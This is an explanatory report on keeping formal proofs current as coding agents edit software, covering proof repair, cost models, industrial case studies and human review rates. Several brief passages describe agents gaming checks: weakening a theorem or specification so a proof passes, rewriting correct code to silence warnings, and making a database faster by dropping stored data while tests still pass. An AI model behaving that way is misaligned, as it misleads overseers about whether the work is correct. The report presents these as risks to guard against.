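Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to help verify xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. The proof is about the compiled kernel, so it can be affected by changes in the machine code that would not affect a proof about the source.

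Kaashoek and Zeldovich found and fixed 11 bugs in xv6 while verifying it. Apart from those fixes and a few other minor changes, they verified the standard version, which wasn't designed to be verified. Because the kernel changed so little, the project offers little evidence of how often proofs break when agents edit code constantly.

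## How are broken proofs repaired, and is it cheaper to prove again?

When an edit breaks a proof but the code is still correct, a person or an agent can repair the old proof or discard it and search for a new one. Researchers worked on repair for years because people wrote proofs by hand and replacing them took a lot of work. Agents now write proofs quickly enough that starting again is a serious option.

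### Repair before language models

In 2018 Ringer, Yazdani and colleagues described PUMPKIN PATCH, a Coq tool that learns a repair from an example. Suppose the lemma about `readLength` used to guarantee a result of at most 4096 and now guarantees at most 2000. Twenty other proofs relied on the old lemma. A programmer repairs one of them by adding the step that a number no greater than 2000 is also no greater than 4096. PUMPKIN PATCH compares the two versions of that proof, isolates the new step and turns it into a general lemma:

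```
patch : ∀ n, n ≤ 2000 → n ≤ 4096
```

The other nineteen proofs can then combine this patch with the new lemma. The tool compares the complete formal proofs that the kernel checks, so it doesn't matter which tactics produced them. But someone has to repair the first proof, and some edits have no patch. For example, if the cap rises to 6000, the new lemma no longer implies the old one.

PUMPKIN Pi, which Ringer, Porter and colleagues published in 2021, repairs proofs after a change to a data type, provided that the old and new types hold the same information. For example, a program might keep the headers of waiting messages in a queue:

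```
inductive Queue
  | empty
  | add (b0 b1 : Nat) (rest : Queue)
```

A theorem states that loading the whole queue requests at most 4096 bytes per header. The proof is by induction and has two cases. An empty queue requests nothing, and adding a header raises the total by at most 4096 bytes. Someone then edits the queue type to list `add` before `empty`. The kernel stores a proof by induction as a rule applied to one proof per case, in the order the type lists them. The old proof now has the `empty` case where the `add` case should be, so the kernel rejects it.

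PUMPKIN Pi repairs the proof in four steps:

1. It finds functions that convert an old queue to a new one and back, and proves that a round trip changes nothing. For some changes the user has to supply these functions.
2. From the functions, it works out what should replace each part of the old type, including the induction rule.
3. It rewrites the whole proof with these replacements.
4. It turns the result into a suggested tactic script, so that people can maintain it.

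In this case, the third step comes down to swapping two arguments:

```
old:  Queue.rec emptyCase addCase q
new:  Queue.rec addCase emptyCase q
```

The new proof doesn't mention the old type, so the project can delete that type. Other changes are harder. For instance, binary numbers have different cases from numbers that count up from zero one at a time, and users had to give PUMPKIN Pi more help to convert proofs between the two.

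Both tools deal with changes to definitions and statements, but Sisyphus, a 2023 tool by Gopinathan, Keoliya and Sergey, handles a rewritten program whose specification stays the same. The main difficulty is finding new loop invariants, statements that hold on every pass through a loop.

Suppose a loop adds the sizes 3, 5 and 2 from left to right, and its proof uses the invariant that after i steps, the total equals the sum of the first i sizes. The new version adds them from right to left, so the total after one step is 2 instead of 3, and the old invariant is false. Sisyphus runs the old and new programs on the same inputs to match up corresponding points. It builds candidate invariants from expressions in the old proof and discards any that fail on the test runs. "The total equals the sum of the last i sizes" would pass, because it matches the new loop's totals of 2, 7 and 10.

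Sisyphus then builds a new Coq proof from the surviving invariants and leaves whatever it can't prove to a person. It repaired the proofs of all ten OCaml functions its developers tested it on, except for a few easy obligations.

### The loop that agents use

Baldur, by First, Rabe and colleagues (2023), was an early system in which language models repaired proofs. One model wrote a complete Isabelle proof. If the proof failed, a second model received it with the error message and wrote another. Together with an older tool, Baldur proved 65.7 percent of 6,336 theorems. This is a rate for first-time proof, since Baldur was repairing its own failed attempts rather than proofs broken by an edit.

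Newer agents extend this into a loop:

1. The proof assistant returns an error and the goal that remains unproved.
2. The agent looks up definitions and lemmas that might help.
3. It changes the proof, or writes a new one.
4. The proof assistant checks the result.
5. If the check fails, the agent starts again with the new error, until it succeeds or reaches a limit on time or money.

An agent can use the same loop to prove a new theorem or repair a broken proof. When repairing a proof, it also has a version that used to work.

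*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C program that processes an array. The agent has one hypothesis that every element before position i fits in 32 bits, and another that element i does. It has to prove the same for any position j up to and including i. It first applies the hypothesis about earlier elements. Rocq's output shows that this requires j < i, but the agent has only j ≤ i. The agent goes back and splits the proof into the cases j < i and j = i, and its first attempt now works for j < i.

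For j = i, the agent already has the fact it needs, but it is stated using a definition, `is_sint32`, that Rocq doesn't unfold automatically. The agent prints the definition, unfolds it and finishes with an arithmetic tactic. An older agent, AutoRocq, found the same two cases and printed the same definition, but never unfolded it and used up its token budget.

### What happens when an agent restarts after each failure

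Afonso and colleagues compared the two agents on 200 lemmas about C programs from a verification competition and 80 about the Linux kernel. All the tasks were first-time proofs. They also tested a version of ProofCoder that discarded the whole proof after each failed attempt. Each version in the table used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol model.

| | C programs: proved | Average cost | Linux kernel: proved | Average cost |
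|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRocq | 94 of 200 | $0.177 | 38 of 80 | $0.388 |
| ProofCoder | 120 of 200 | $0.084 | 48 of 80 | $0.182 |
| ProofCoder, restarting after each failure | 81 of 200 | $0.192 | 24 of 80 | $0.403 |

The last row tests starting again directly, by comparing ProofCoder with a version that restarts. If the average costs cover every lemma the agents tried, ProofCoder spent about 14 cents for each C lemma it proved, and the restarting version spent about 47 cents. For the kernel lemmas, the figures were 30 cents and $1.34.

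This supports keeping an old proof, but only indirectly. The discarded attempts were minutes old and aimed at the same theorem, so they may have fitted it better than a proof of last week's code would. But they had never worked, whereas a proof broken by an edit was complete before the edit. The success rates are also hard to interpret because no one has established that all the lemmas are provable.

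### Finding the right lemmas in a large project

A large project can have thousands of definitions and lemmas, and an agent has to find the few that a proof needs. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this affects first-time proof. It uses 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects, such as verified compilers and protocols, with the proofs removed. For each theorem, a model wrote eight proofs and could repair each one up to three times using Lean's error messages. Each theorem could therefore need up to 32 checks of up to five minutes each, or 2 hours 40 minutes if the checks ran one after another.

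The models received either a short list of definitions and lemmas that the known proof used, or as much of the project as would fit.

| Model | Proved with the short list | Proved with the full project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |

These models are about a year old, and the best models of late 2026 would probably prove more. The gap between the columns matters more for repair. Xin and colleagues call the short list unrealistic because it comes from a known proof, but an agent repairing a broken proof has almost exactly such a list. Even if no step of the old proof still works, the agent can see which lemmas used to be enough. For the two better models, having the short list raised the success rate by six to eight percentage points. The real advantage could be larger, because when a project was too big to fit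 in the model's context, the researchers still included everything on the short list.

Models also did worse on theorems that depended, directly or indirectly, on more of the project's own definitions. Edits elsewhere in the project are most likely to affect these theorems.

### Repairing a compiler along with its proofs

In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) measured repair after a change. The system, ACDC, works on Axon, a small verified compiler that a coding agent wrote in Lean. Each of Axon's optimisations produces a certificate, an argument that the optimised program does the same as the original. A checker accepts or rejects the certificate. The optimisations have no correctness proofs of their own, but a Lean proof shows that the checker never accepts a wrong certificate.

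ACDC runs Axon on random programs and records every fault and rejected certificate. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 then works through the problems one at a time. For each, it finds the cause, changes the code, updates any proof that the change affects, and tests the result.

In one rejection involving division, the checker required the number being divided to correspond to a variable in the original program, although only the divisor can cause a division by zero. The agent relaxed the rule with seven new lines of code and added 29 lines of proof to show that the looser checker still accepts only correct optimisations. Another repair let the checker skip code that can never run, and the proof had to show that it never skips code that can. This repair took 31 new lines of code, 196 new lines of proof, 79 minutes and $43.54, the most of any repair.

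The agent made 23 repairs and eliminated every problem that the tests had found. The medians below come from Rinard's figures for each repair.

| | Repairs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated correctness proofs | 9 | 45 minutes | $8.73 |
| Needed no proof update | 14 | 14 minutes | $2.98 |

The cheapest repair that updated a proof cost $6.71. Repair costs include finding the fault and testing the fix, so the proof work alone cost less. They exclude sessions that failed before a repair succeeded, so the full cost of a working repair may be higher.

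The ACDC agent's perfect record is much better than the 14 successes in 24 VeriPy trials described earlier, but the VeriPy model had only three attempts, while the ACDC agent could continue until its repair passed. Axon is also just one small compiler, written by the same kind of agent that repaired it.

One of the nine repairs shows why a passing proof isn't enough. Axon's proofs rely on a model of how the processor behaves. That model compared floating-point numbers as if their bits were whole numbers, which reverses the order of negative ones. The proofs were valid for the model, but the model didn't match a real processor. The agent corrected the model, replaced 24 lines of proof and restated an axiom about these comparisons. The kernel couldn't check whether the new axiom was true. Rinard's evidence for the change is a test in which 4,600 random programs gave the same results on the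 corrected model and on a real processor.

An old proof can also serve as a template when a change is too large to count as repair. Paraskevopoulou had Claude Code adapt a 4,200-line Rocq proof from one compiler step to a related one. The original proof had taken experts several months. The agent finished the new proof, about 6,000 lines long, in 94.5 hours. Paraskevopoulou guided the agent but wrote none of the proof. How long the new proof would have taken without the template is unknown.

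### Proofs about compiled code

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest set of proofs about existing software so far, which came from a first-time effort. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form.

The specifications came from fuzz tests, which generate a large sample of possible inputs and run a library on them to try to make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

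OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 750,000 per test program. A compiled program with 18,000 RISC-V instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML parser libexpat. In related work, it proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format. The proofs do not cover faults involving multiple threads, dynamic linking or misbehaving hardware.

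These figures don't show what happens when someone edits a library and compiles it again, but the way compilers work gives some idea. Take the cap in `readLength`. RISC-V can load 4096 into a register with one instruction but needs two for 6000:

```
cap 4096:   lui  a1, 1          # a1 = 4096
cap 6000:   lui  a1, 1          # a1 = 4096
            addi a1, a1, 1904   # a1 = 6000
```

The extra instruction takes up four bytes, so the code after it usually moves by that much. Any lemma that gives the exact address of a later instruction is then out of date, even if nobody edited the function containing that instruction. Jumps across the insertion change too, because they record the distance to their target. If the compiler had copied the body of `readLength` into `load`, as it often does with short functions, the instructions of `load` would also be different. A compiler upgrade can change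 nearly every function without any edit to the source.

Some edits are easier to handle when the proof is about machine code. Renaming `n` to `len` can make an SMT solver time out, but it normally produces the same instructions, so a proof about the machine code would still hold.

How much proof an agent could reuse would therefore depend on how the proofs are organised. If each function has its own theorem that holds wherever the function sits in memory, an edit affects only the proofs of functions whose instructions changed. At 33 lines of proof per instruction, a changed function of 100 instructions would need about 3,300 new lines. If the proofs contain fixed addresses throughout, the same edit could break most of the 600,000 lines, although a script could probably update many of the addresses.

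The same question arises for Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal, the messaging protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the machine code of Signal's main library. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of the processor. Someone might need to read and keep those lines, but only a machine needs to check the proofs, which are about 250 times as long.

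### The case for proving again

That ratio is a good reason to treat proofs as disposable. It doesn't matter which proof establishes the theorem, as long as the kernel accepts it. Kleppmann's point that a model's mistakes do little harm applies here too, so an agent can discard the old proof and try again as many times as it needs to.

Proving again also avoids the need to understand what changed. PUMPKIN Pi requires equivalent types and Sisyphus requires an unchanged specification, but a new proof search can run after any edit and doesn't have to reuse a strategy that may no longer suit the code. Several searches can run at once, and failed attempts can still contribute to the result. In the Fermat project, by Anthropic's count, about 7 percent of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from failed attempts.

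Proving again is also getting cheaper. ProofCoder cost an average of 35 cents per C lemma with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8 cents with GPT-6 Sol, which also proved more lemmas. Repair should get cheaper for the same reason, so falling prices alone don't favour either method.

Failed attempts are harmless only if the agent can't change what it has to prove, since it could otherwise pass the check by weakening the specification. ProofCoder's agent can't edit the theorem or leave gaps in the proof, and AlphaProof Code checks every proof against a specification that people have approved.

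### When is repair cheaper?

Suppose an attempt to repair a proof costs r and succeeds with probability q. Proving the theorem again costs G on average. If an agent tries repair first and proves again only when that fails, the average cost is

r + (1 − q)G

This is less than G when

r < qG

So a repair that works half the time is worth trying if it costs less than half as much as a new proof. The formula also works for time if r and G are in minutes.

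A new attempt can fail as well, and then someone has to step in. If an attempt costs g and succeeds with probability p, and a failure costs h in human time, then

G = g + (1 − p)h

For the C lemmas, ProofCoder's figures give g = $0.084 and p = 0.6. If human time were free, a repair with a 50% chance of success would be worth at most about 4 cents. If each failure takes $20 of someone's time, G rises to $8.08, and the same repair is worth up to $4.04. A repair with a 10% chance would be worth up to 81 cents. With failures this expensive, the price of tokens matters much less than the chance of ending up with no proof.

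The one-line fixes that Mandiga and Li tried usually worked and needed no language model. For these fixes, r is little more than what it takes to run Lean once, so an agent should almost always try them first.

The formula assumes that repair is equally likely to work on easy and hard theorems, but it probably works best on theorems that are also easy to prove again. If so, the G on the right of the inequality should be the cost of proving only those theorems again, and repair saves less than the formula suggests.

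Axon's figures can't show whether repairing a proof is cheaper than proving again. A typical repair in Axon cost about a hundred times as much as one of ProofCoder's attempts, but it included finding a fault in a compiler, changing the code and testing it, and the proofs were about different things. A fair comparison would give an agent the same set of edits twice, once with the old proofs and once without, and none of these experiments did that.

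### Cost per edit, and delay

How much an agent re-proves matters more than which method it chooses. Suppose a project has 1,000 lemmas and an edit breaks five. At ProofCoder's prices, attempting those five again would cost 42 cents, while attempting all 1,000 would cost $84 and take 64 hours of agent time. With 1,000 such edits an hour, the hourly cost would be $420 for the broken lemmas alone or $84,000 for all of them. Regeneration is affordable only when something, such as a contract or a lemma, limits how many proofs each edit breaks.

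A repair may also be out of date by the time it is finished. At that rate, about 740 more edits would arrive during a typical 45-minute Axon repair. If each edit had a one in a thousand chance of affecting the same proof, 48 percent of repairs would still fit the code when they were finished. ProofCoder averaged just under four minutes for each C lemma, so at the same odds about 94 percent of its proofs would still fit. This favours the quicker method for each proof, and short proofs over long ones. Running several agents in parallel doesn't reduce the risk, because each repair still takes as long.

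### Growing proof libraries

Agents tend to add more proof than they remove. The nine Axon repairs that updated proofs added 575 lines to the proofs and the checker's formal description, and removed 281. Proving from scratch may add even more, because each new proof can include its own helper lemmas, many of them duplicates, as in the Fermat project.

Machines have to check a proof even if nobody reads it, so a fresh proof that is cheaper to produce than a repair can still cost more overall if it takes longer to check. Suppose a fresh proof saves 10 cents compared with a careful repair but takes 10 seconds longer to check. If an hour on one processor core costs 5 cents, the saving is gone after 720 checks. At 1,000 edits an hour, that would take less than an hour if every edit triggered the check, or about a month if one edit in a thousand did.

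An agent can reduce this burden later, when no edit is waiting, by deleting unused lemmas, merging duplicates and looking for shorter proofs. This is safer than most software clean-up, because a shorter proof that the kernel accepts for the same theorem is as valid as the original.

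## What has checking every change achieved in working projects?

Facebook, now Meta, used Infer, the analyser that stores a summary of each function. The company found that the same analysis could be almost useless or very useful, depending on when developers saw the results.

### Infer at Facebook

In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues describe how a team at Facebook first ran Infer overnight on a whole codebase. The team assigned 20 to 30 of the reported faults to developers, who fixed almost none of them, although the team thought that fewer than 20 percent of the reports were false alarms. It then ran Infer on each proposed change and posted the findings as comments during code review. Developers fixed more than 70 percent of these reports, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same.

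Distefano and colleagues give two reasons. During review, the developer still has the code in mind and doesn't have to drop other work to deal with the report. The report also reaches the right person automatically, whereas it can be hard to tell who should fix a fault that has been in the codebase for years.

Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes the same pattern for faults in general. Engineers can fix a fault in minutes if a tool finds it while they type and in hours if it turns up in review, but a fault in production can take days. Timing probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the faults that reach production are likely to be harder.

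Infer's comments took 15 to 20 minutes to appear on average, including the time to fetch and build the code. Facebook's separate security analyser was fast enough not to need incremental analysis. *Static analysis for security at the Facebook scale*, a 2016 talk by Logozzo and Bouaziz, reported that the analyser could process the company's codebase from scratch in 13 minutes, partly because it concentrated on the properties that matter to security engineers. At 1,000 changes an hour, running this analysis on every change would still mean about 217 analyses running at once.

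The author of a change normally fixed whatever Infer found in it. Later, Facebook's *Getafix* suggested some of the fixes, using patterns learned from thousands of earlier changes by engineers.

In *Formal Methods at Scale*, O'Hearn calls this kind of approach "pay as you go" verification, because a team gets useful results without first writing specifications. The alternative is to specify many interfaces and complete the proofs before seeing any benefit.

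By 2019, developers had fixed more than 100,000 faults that Infer reported. It is unclear how much Meta relies on Infer today. A case study for the REF, Britain's 2021 assessment of university research, describes a large-scale roll-out, but it was written before coding agents were common.

The fix rate would also be less informative if agents wrote the changes. People ignored reports that arrived at a bad time, but an agent acts on every report it receives. An agent told to clear every warning could reach a fix rate of 100 percent by rewriting even correct code that triggered false alarms.

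### Amazon's s2n

s2n is Amazon's open-source implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. By 2018, Amazon and Galois, a formal-methods company, had proofs about parts of it running in continuous integration. They covered the code that authenticates messages (HMAC), the random number generator, and the order of steps when two computers set up a connection.

The HMAC proof shows how a proof can keep working after most edits. The SAW tool works out symbolically what the C code computes, then uses solvers to check that the result matches a short mathematical specification. The proof script describes each function's arguments and memory but not the steps inside it, so SAW can often prove a rewritten function body without help. Someone has to edit the script if a programmer adds an argument or changes a structure's memory layout.

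Galois' *Proofs Should Repair Themselves* reports that projects with this kind of setup can recheck an edit within seconds. But when a programmer restructures the code too much, the tools usually can't find a new proof, even if the code is correct. A proof expert then has to rebuild the proof by hand, so companies placed these experts alongside their ordinary engineers. Galois concluded that this couldn't scale because there were too few experts.

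Part of its answer was to separate the fundamental properties in a proof from the accidental ones. For `readLength`, the fundamental property is that the result is at most 4096. An accidental one is that `n` holds the uncapped length after the first line. A rewrite that never stores the uncapped length makes the accidental property meaningless and breaks any proof that mixes the two, even though the fundamental property still holds.

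Galois also wanted tools that search for a repair close to the break, learn from earlier repairs, and explain a proposed fix in terms developers understand. Such a tool might also show that no repair exists and suggest changing the program instead. Coding agents now do some of this. Galois' 2026 post *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can automate the hardest parts of verification. Its evidence is mostly AI's success in mathematics, which doesn't show how much work it takes agents to maintain proofs about changing software.

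### Proofs about a model of the code

Amazon took a different approach with Cedar, its language for access rules such as who may open a file. It wrote the production engine in Rust and a simpler model of it in Lean, then proved properties of the model. Those proofs still pass even if an edit to the Rust code introduces a serious fault. Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, calls this a common problem with verification tools.

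Amazon deals with it through differential testing. A program generates random rules and requests, runs them through both the model and the Rust engine, and reports any difference. Butterley (2025), in *Mysterious quote suggests that Lean is faster than Rust*, quotes Amazon's running times of 5 microseconds per test in Lean and 7 in Rust. Running a million tests through both therefore takes about 12 seconds on one processor core, excluding the time to generate them.

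Suppose an edit introduces a fault that affects one random test in a million. The chance that N tests reveal it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N

That comes to 63 percent for a million tests and 99 percent for five million, which take a minute to run. The tests can still miss a fault that depends on a combination the generator never produces. By Amazon's count, writing the proofs exposed four bugs in Cedar, and random testing exposed 21 more.

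This arrangement suits frequent edits because engineers can optimise the Rust code without changing any proofs. When the language itself changes, they have to update the model and its proofs as well.

A translation tool can keep the model closer to the code. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers use a tool called Aeneas to translate parts of SymCrypt, the company's cryptographic library, from Rust into a form that Lean can analyse. After an edit, they can translate the code again and see which proofs fail. AI helps write the proofs, while experts remain responsible for the important specifications and assumptions.

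### Lean Squad

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a GitHub workflow in which agents study a repository, write specifications and prove theorems in Lean, with almost no human involvement. Across three real codebases, the workflow produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in the software that flies a drone.

The bugs are better evidence than the number of theorems, because an agent can prove many true statements that no one needs. For example, it could prove separately that the result of `readLength` is at most 4096, at most 4097 and so on. The agent also infers what the code should do partly from the code itself, so if someone has already deleted the cap by mistake, it might treat a limit of 65,535 as intended and prove it.

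A drone autopilot is unlikely to be written in Lean, so these theorems are presumably about Lean versions of parts of the program. If so, they have the same weakness as Cedar's proofs. After an edit to the original code, every theorem still passes, but the results describe the old code until an agent updates the Lean version.

The workflow can run again as a repository changes, but the totals for theorems and bugs don't show how many proofs survived later edits or how much work it took to update them. Finding bugs can be worthwhile even if no one maintains the proofs. Lorica gives another example from Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, who had Claude try such tools on the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building applications. A few prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes, including some for bugs that depended on the order in which operations happened.

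### lean-zip: optimising under a theorem

lean-zip, the compression library mentioned earlier, doesn't need a separate model, because the program itself is in Lean. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains how Kim Morrison's experiment began. Claude wrote a readable version of zlib, a widely used C library, and ran zlib's existing tests on it. It then proved a theorem whose main statement is

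```
decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data
```

This holds at every compression level for any data smaller than 1 GiB. The size limit came from the way Claude built the proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

The next step was to make the code faster. One way is to keep the readable version and prove that a faster one always gives the same output:

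```
compressFast data level = compress data level
```

The round-trip theorem then applies to the fast version too. After another optimisation that leaves the output unchanged, such as a better memory layout, an agent has to replace only the proof that the two versions agree. An optimisation that compresses the data better changes the output, so the agent needs a new proof that decompression restores the original.

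Lorica reports that agents repeatedly optimised lean-zip while Lean checked the proof after each change. The project couldn't accept a change that broke the guarantee until the proof worked again. Lean-zip compressed a 212 MB set of files in 4.57 seconds, 21 percent less time than the 5.77 seconds a Rust library took. It used more memory than the Rust library, and some other highly optimised libraries were still faster.

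Lorica also describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed its tests. lean-zip's theorem would rule out the equivalent change to a compressor, because a compressor that discarded data couldn't restore it.

But the theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input. The format allows a compressor to store data unchanged inside a valid file, which would satisfy the theorem and probably run quickly. An agent could also change the compressor and decompressor together so that they still worked with each other but not with standard software. The project therefore still needs benchmarks for speed and size, and tests against files from other programs.

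The theorem can change too. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026) shows a related theorem, for the raw compressed format, that lets the caller choose the size limit, which is more flexible than fixing it at 1 GiB. An agent could just as easily weaken a theorem, for example by lowering a limit until a difficult proof passed. Lean would accept the weaker version, so someone has to review changes to the statement even if no one reads the proof.

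CC counts about 653 merged pull requests in lean-zip between 19 February and 22 April 2026, or about ten a day. Both faults found in the fuzzing test described earlier were in code that lean-zip's theorems don't cover.

Rechecking a finished Lean proof also takes less computing time than it used to. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. A stricter setting runs four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. Con-leche can recheck all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads. Excluding the export, that is at most 800 core-seconds, or about 6 percent of the computing time for the full Mathlib build described earlier. A project could therefore run an independent check on every change without using much more computing time.

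### Hundreds of commits a day

evm-asm is a busier project. Its agents write machine-level code for the Ethereum Virtual Machine, which runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain, and prove that code correct in Lean. In May 2026, CC put it at about 1.8 million lines in 9,904 Lean files, with at least 52 of the virtual machine's operations proved and 200 to 600 commits a day.

zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* describes the routine. Agents open pull requests that add theorems or reorganise proofs, continuous integration checks them, and a developer looks through the code on a phone and merges it. The developer says that agents sometimes make mistakes but notice them when a proof gets stuck.

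The code for adding two 256-bit numbers has 30 instructions of four bytes each. Its theorem covers the code between the addresses `base` and `base + 120`, where `base` can be any starting address, so the theorem still applies if an edit elsewhere moves the code. This avoids the problem with fixed addresses described earlier. The theorem states that the sum replaces one of the two numbers in memory, and it lists what each register holds afterwards.

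The theorem does include some accidental details, such as which registers the code uses. An agent that chose different registers would have to change the theorem's statement as well as its proof, even if the addition still gave the right answer. The proof is only about 20 lines long, so redoing it might take little work.

Gopinathan (2026), in *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, went further in optimising code that must still satisfy a theorem. FizzBuzz is a counting game in which words replace some of the numbers, and programmers compete to print its output as fast as possible. Agents wrote 1,053 lines of assembly and proved one theorem about every byte the program prints, with up to 64 threads. The program averaged about 336 GB a second, compared with a human record of 224 GB a second set on an older processor. Gopinathan reports that on the same machine, the program's slowest run, at 334 GB a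 second, was still faster than the fastest recorded human run.

The agents also built the model of the processor and Linux that the proof relies on. A mistake in that model could make the theorem false for a real machine, as happened with Axon's floating-point comparisons. Running the program can reveal such mistakes, but only in the cases someone tries.

### Why did these projects work?

| Project | What the check covers | Who repairs a failure | Reported result |
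|---|---|---|---|
| Infer | Certain kinds of fault | The author of the change | More than 70% of reports fixed, compared with almost none from overnight runs |
| s2n | Selected cryptographic code | Proof experts, when the tools can't | Small edits rechecked within seconds |
| Cedar | A Lean model, with random tests of the Rust code | Amazon's engineers | 4 bugs found by proof, 21 by testing |
| Lean Squad | Properties that agents choose | Agents | More than 1,200 theorems, and real bugs |
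| lean-zip | Decompression restores the original data | Agents | 21% less time than a Rust library on one benchmark |
| evm-asm | What each operation does to registers and memory | Agents | At least 52 operations proved |

Infer succeeded in large part because it checked narrow properties. Developers didn't have to write specifications, and the tool could report a fault without proving the rest of the program correct. Microsoft had a similar experience with the solver Z3. According to slides from Lean (2026), Z3 helped Microsoft find thousands of defects, but proofs about whole programs were too brittle because small edits broke them. The slides promote Lean as the alternative, so they aren't a neutral comparison.

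However, a broad property can also survive edits. lean-zip's theorem covers the whole process of compression and decompression. It survives because it describes the result without specifying the method, much like the HMAC specification in s2n.

These specifications are also unusually stable. Published standards define HMAC and the zlib format, and Ethereum defines its addition operation. Agents can rewrite the code many times without anyone having to redefine "correct". In most business software, by contrast, customers keep asking for new behaviour, so an edit often changes the specification along with the code. Cedar is closer to this case because Amazon designs the language itself, and Cedar's proofs cover a separate model.

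Slow-changing code probably helped s2n, where each broken proof could need an expert to fix it. It can't explain how lean-zip and evm-asm kept their proofs up to date, because their agents changed the code and proofs many times a day. Easy repair is a more likely explanation for those two, but the evidence is indirect. Lorica, CC and zkSecurity don't report how many proofs broke, how many repairs failed or how long a typical repair took. A project can merge hundreds of changes because repair is easy, or because most changes don't break existing proofs. Many of evm-asm's commits add theorems or tidy up proofs, so the second possibility may account for much of its speed.

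None of these projects came close to Cursor's peak of 1,000 commits an hour. Even at 600 commits a day, evm-asm averaged 25 an hour. A mathematics project described on Reservoir, Lean's package index, made 8,983 commits in under two weeks, or at least 27 an hour, but its theorems don't have to be updated to match changing code.

At evm-asm's pace, finding enough machine time to check every commit should be easy. If its files take as long per line to build as Mathlib's, a clean build would take about 7 minutes on the large server described earlier, and three such servers could rebuild the whole project for each of 25 commits an hour. Human attention is harder to increase, since reviewing a day's 600 commits at one minute each would take the developer ten hours.

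## What gets skipped when checking falls behind?

If a project's checks can't keep up with its agents, it has to slow the agents down or let some changes through with less checking. Human review is the hardest check to speed up.

### Human review

Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that in mid-2026 the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from about 10 percent to about 40 percent in a month. The rise coincided with the release of two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The figures come from Cursor, which sells coding agents. They count developers rather than changes, and a developer who skips the manual step may still read the whole pull request before merging it.

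Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 44.3 percent of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and early June 2026 had no human reviewer other than the author. The person who ran the agent may still have read every line of some of these changes. The sample covers only public repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars. Even if it were random, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. The rates for individual agents are much less certain because the sample averages only about 38 pull requests per agent.

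Two academic studies are far larger. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected more than 2.5 million pull requests from 2,860 repositories. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared 9,616 agent pull requests with 5,574 human ones from the same repositories.

| Study | Measure | Agents | People |
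|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged in February 2026 with no human review | about 12% | about 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged with no human review, average per project | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged with no human reviewer except the author, average per project | 74.6% | 52.0% |
| Duma and colleagues | No human reviewer | 69.9% | 69.2% |

Estimates of the share of agents' changes merged without review range from 12 to 75 percent, depending on what counts as a review and how the researchers average the results. The 12 percent figure pools all the pull requests from one recent month, so busy projects dominate it. The per-project averages give every project equal weight and cover the period from about May 2025, including the first months, when projects merged over half of agents' changes unreviewed. Review became more common in this data, at least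 until February 2026.

The reviewer is often the person who ran the agent. In the average project, the author was the only person to take part in 40.1 percent of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5 percent of human ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the developer who ran the agent is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is checking their own work if the agent counts as a tool.

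People who comment on a pull request may not be evaluating the code. Duma and colleagues classed 26 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests as instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error. The figure was under 2 percent for human pull requests.

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent between the first and last tenth of their reviews, and the average number of comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The agents' changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human changes in the same repositories fell. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure code quality, so the agents may have improved. A later study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*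 (2026), also found the rise in approvals, but it didn't find that comments took on the lower-effort wording it had predicted.

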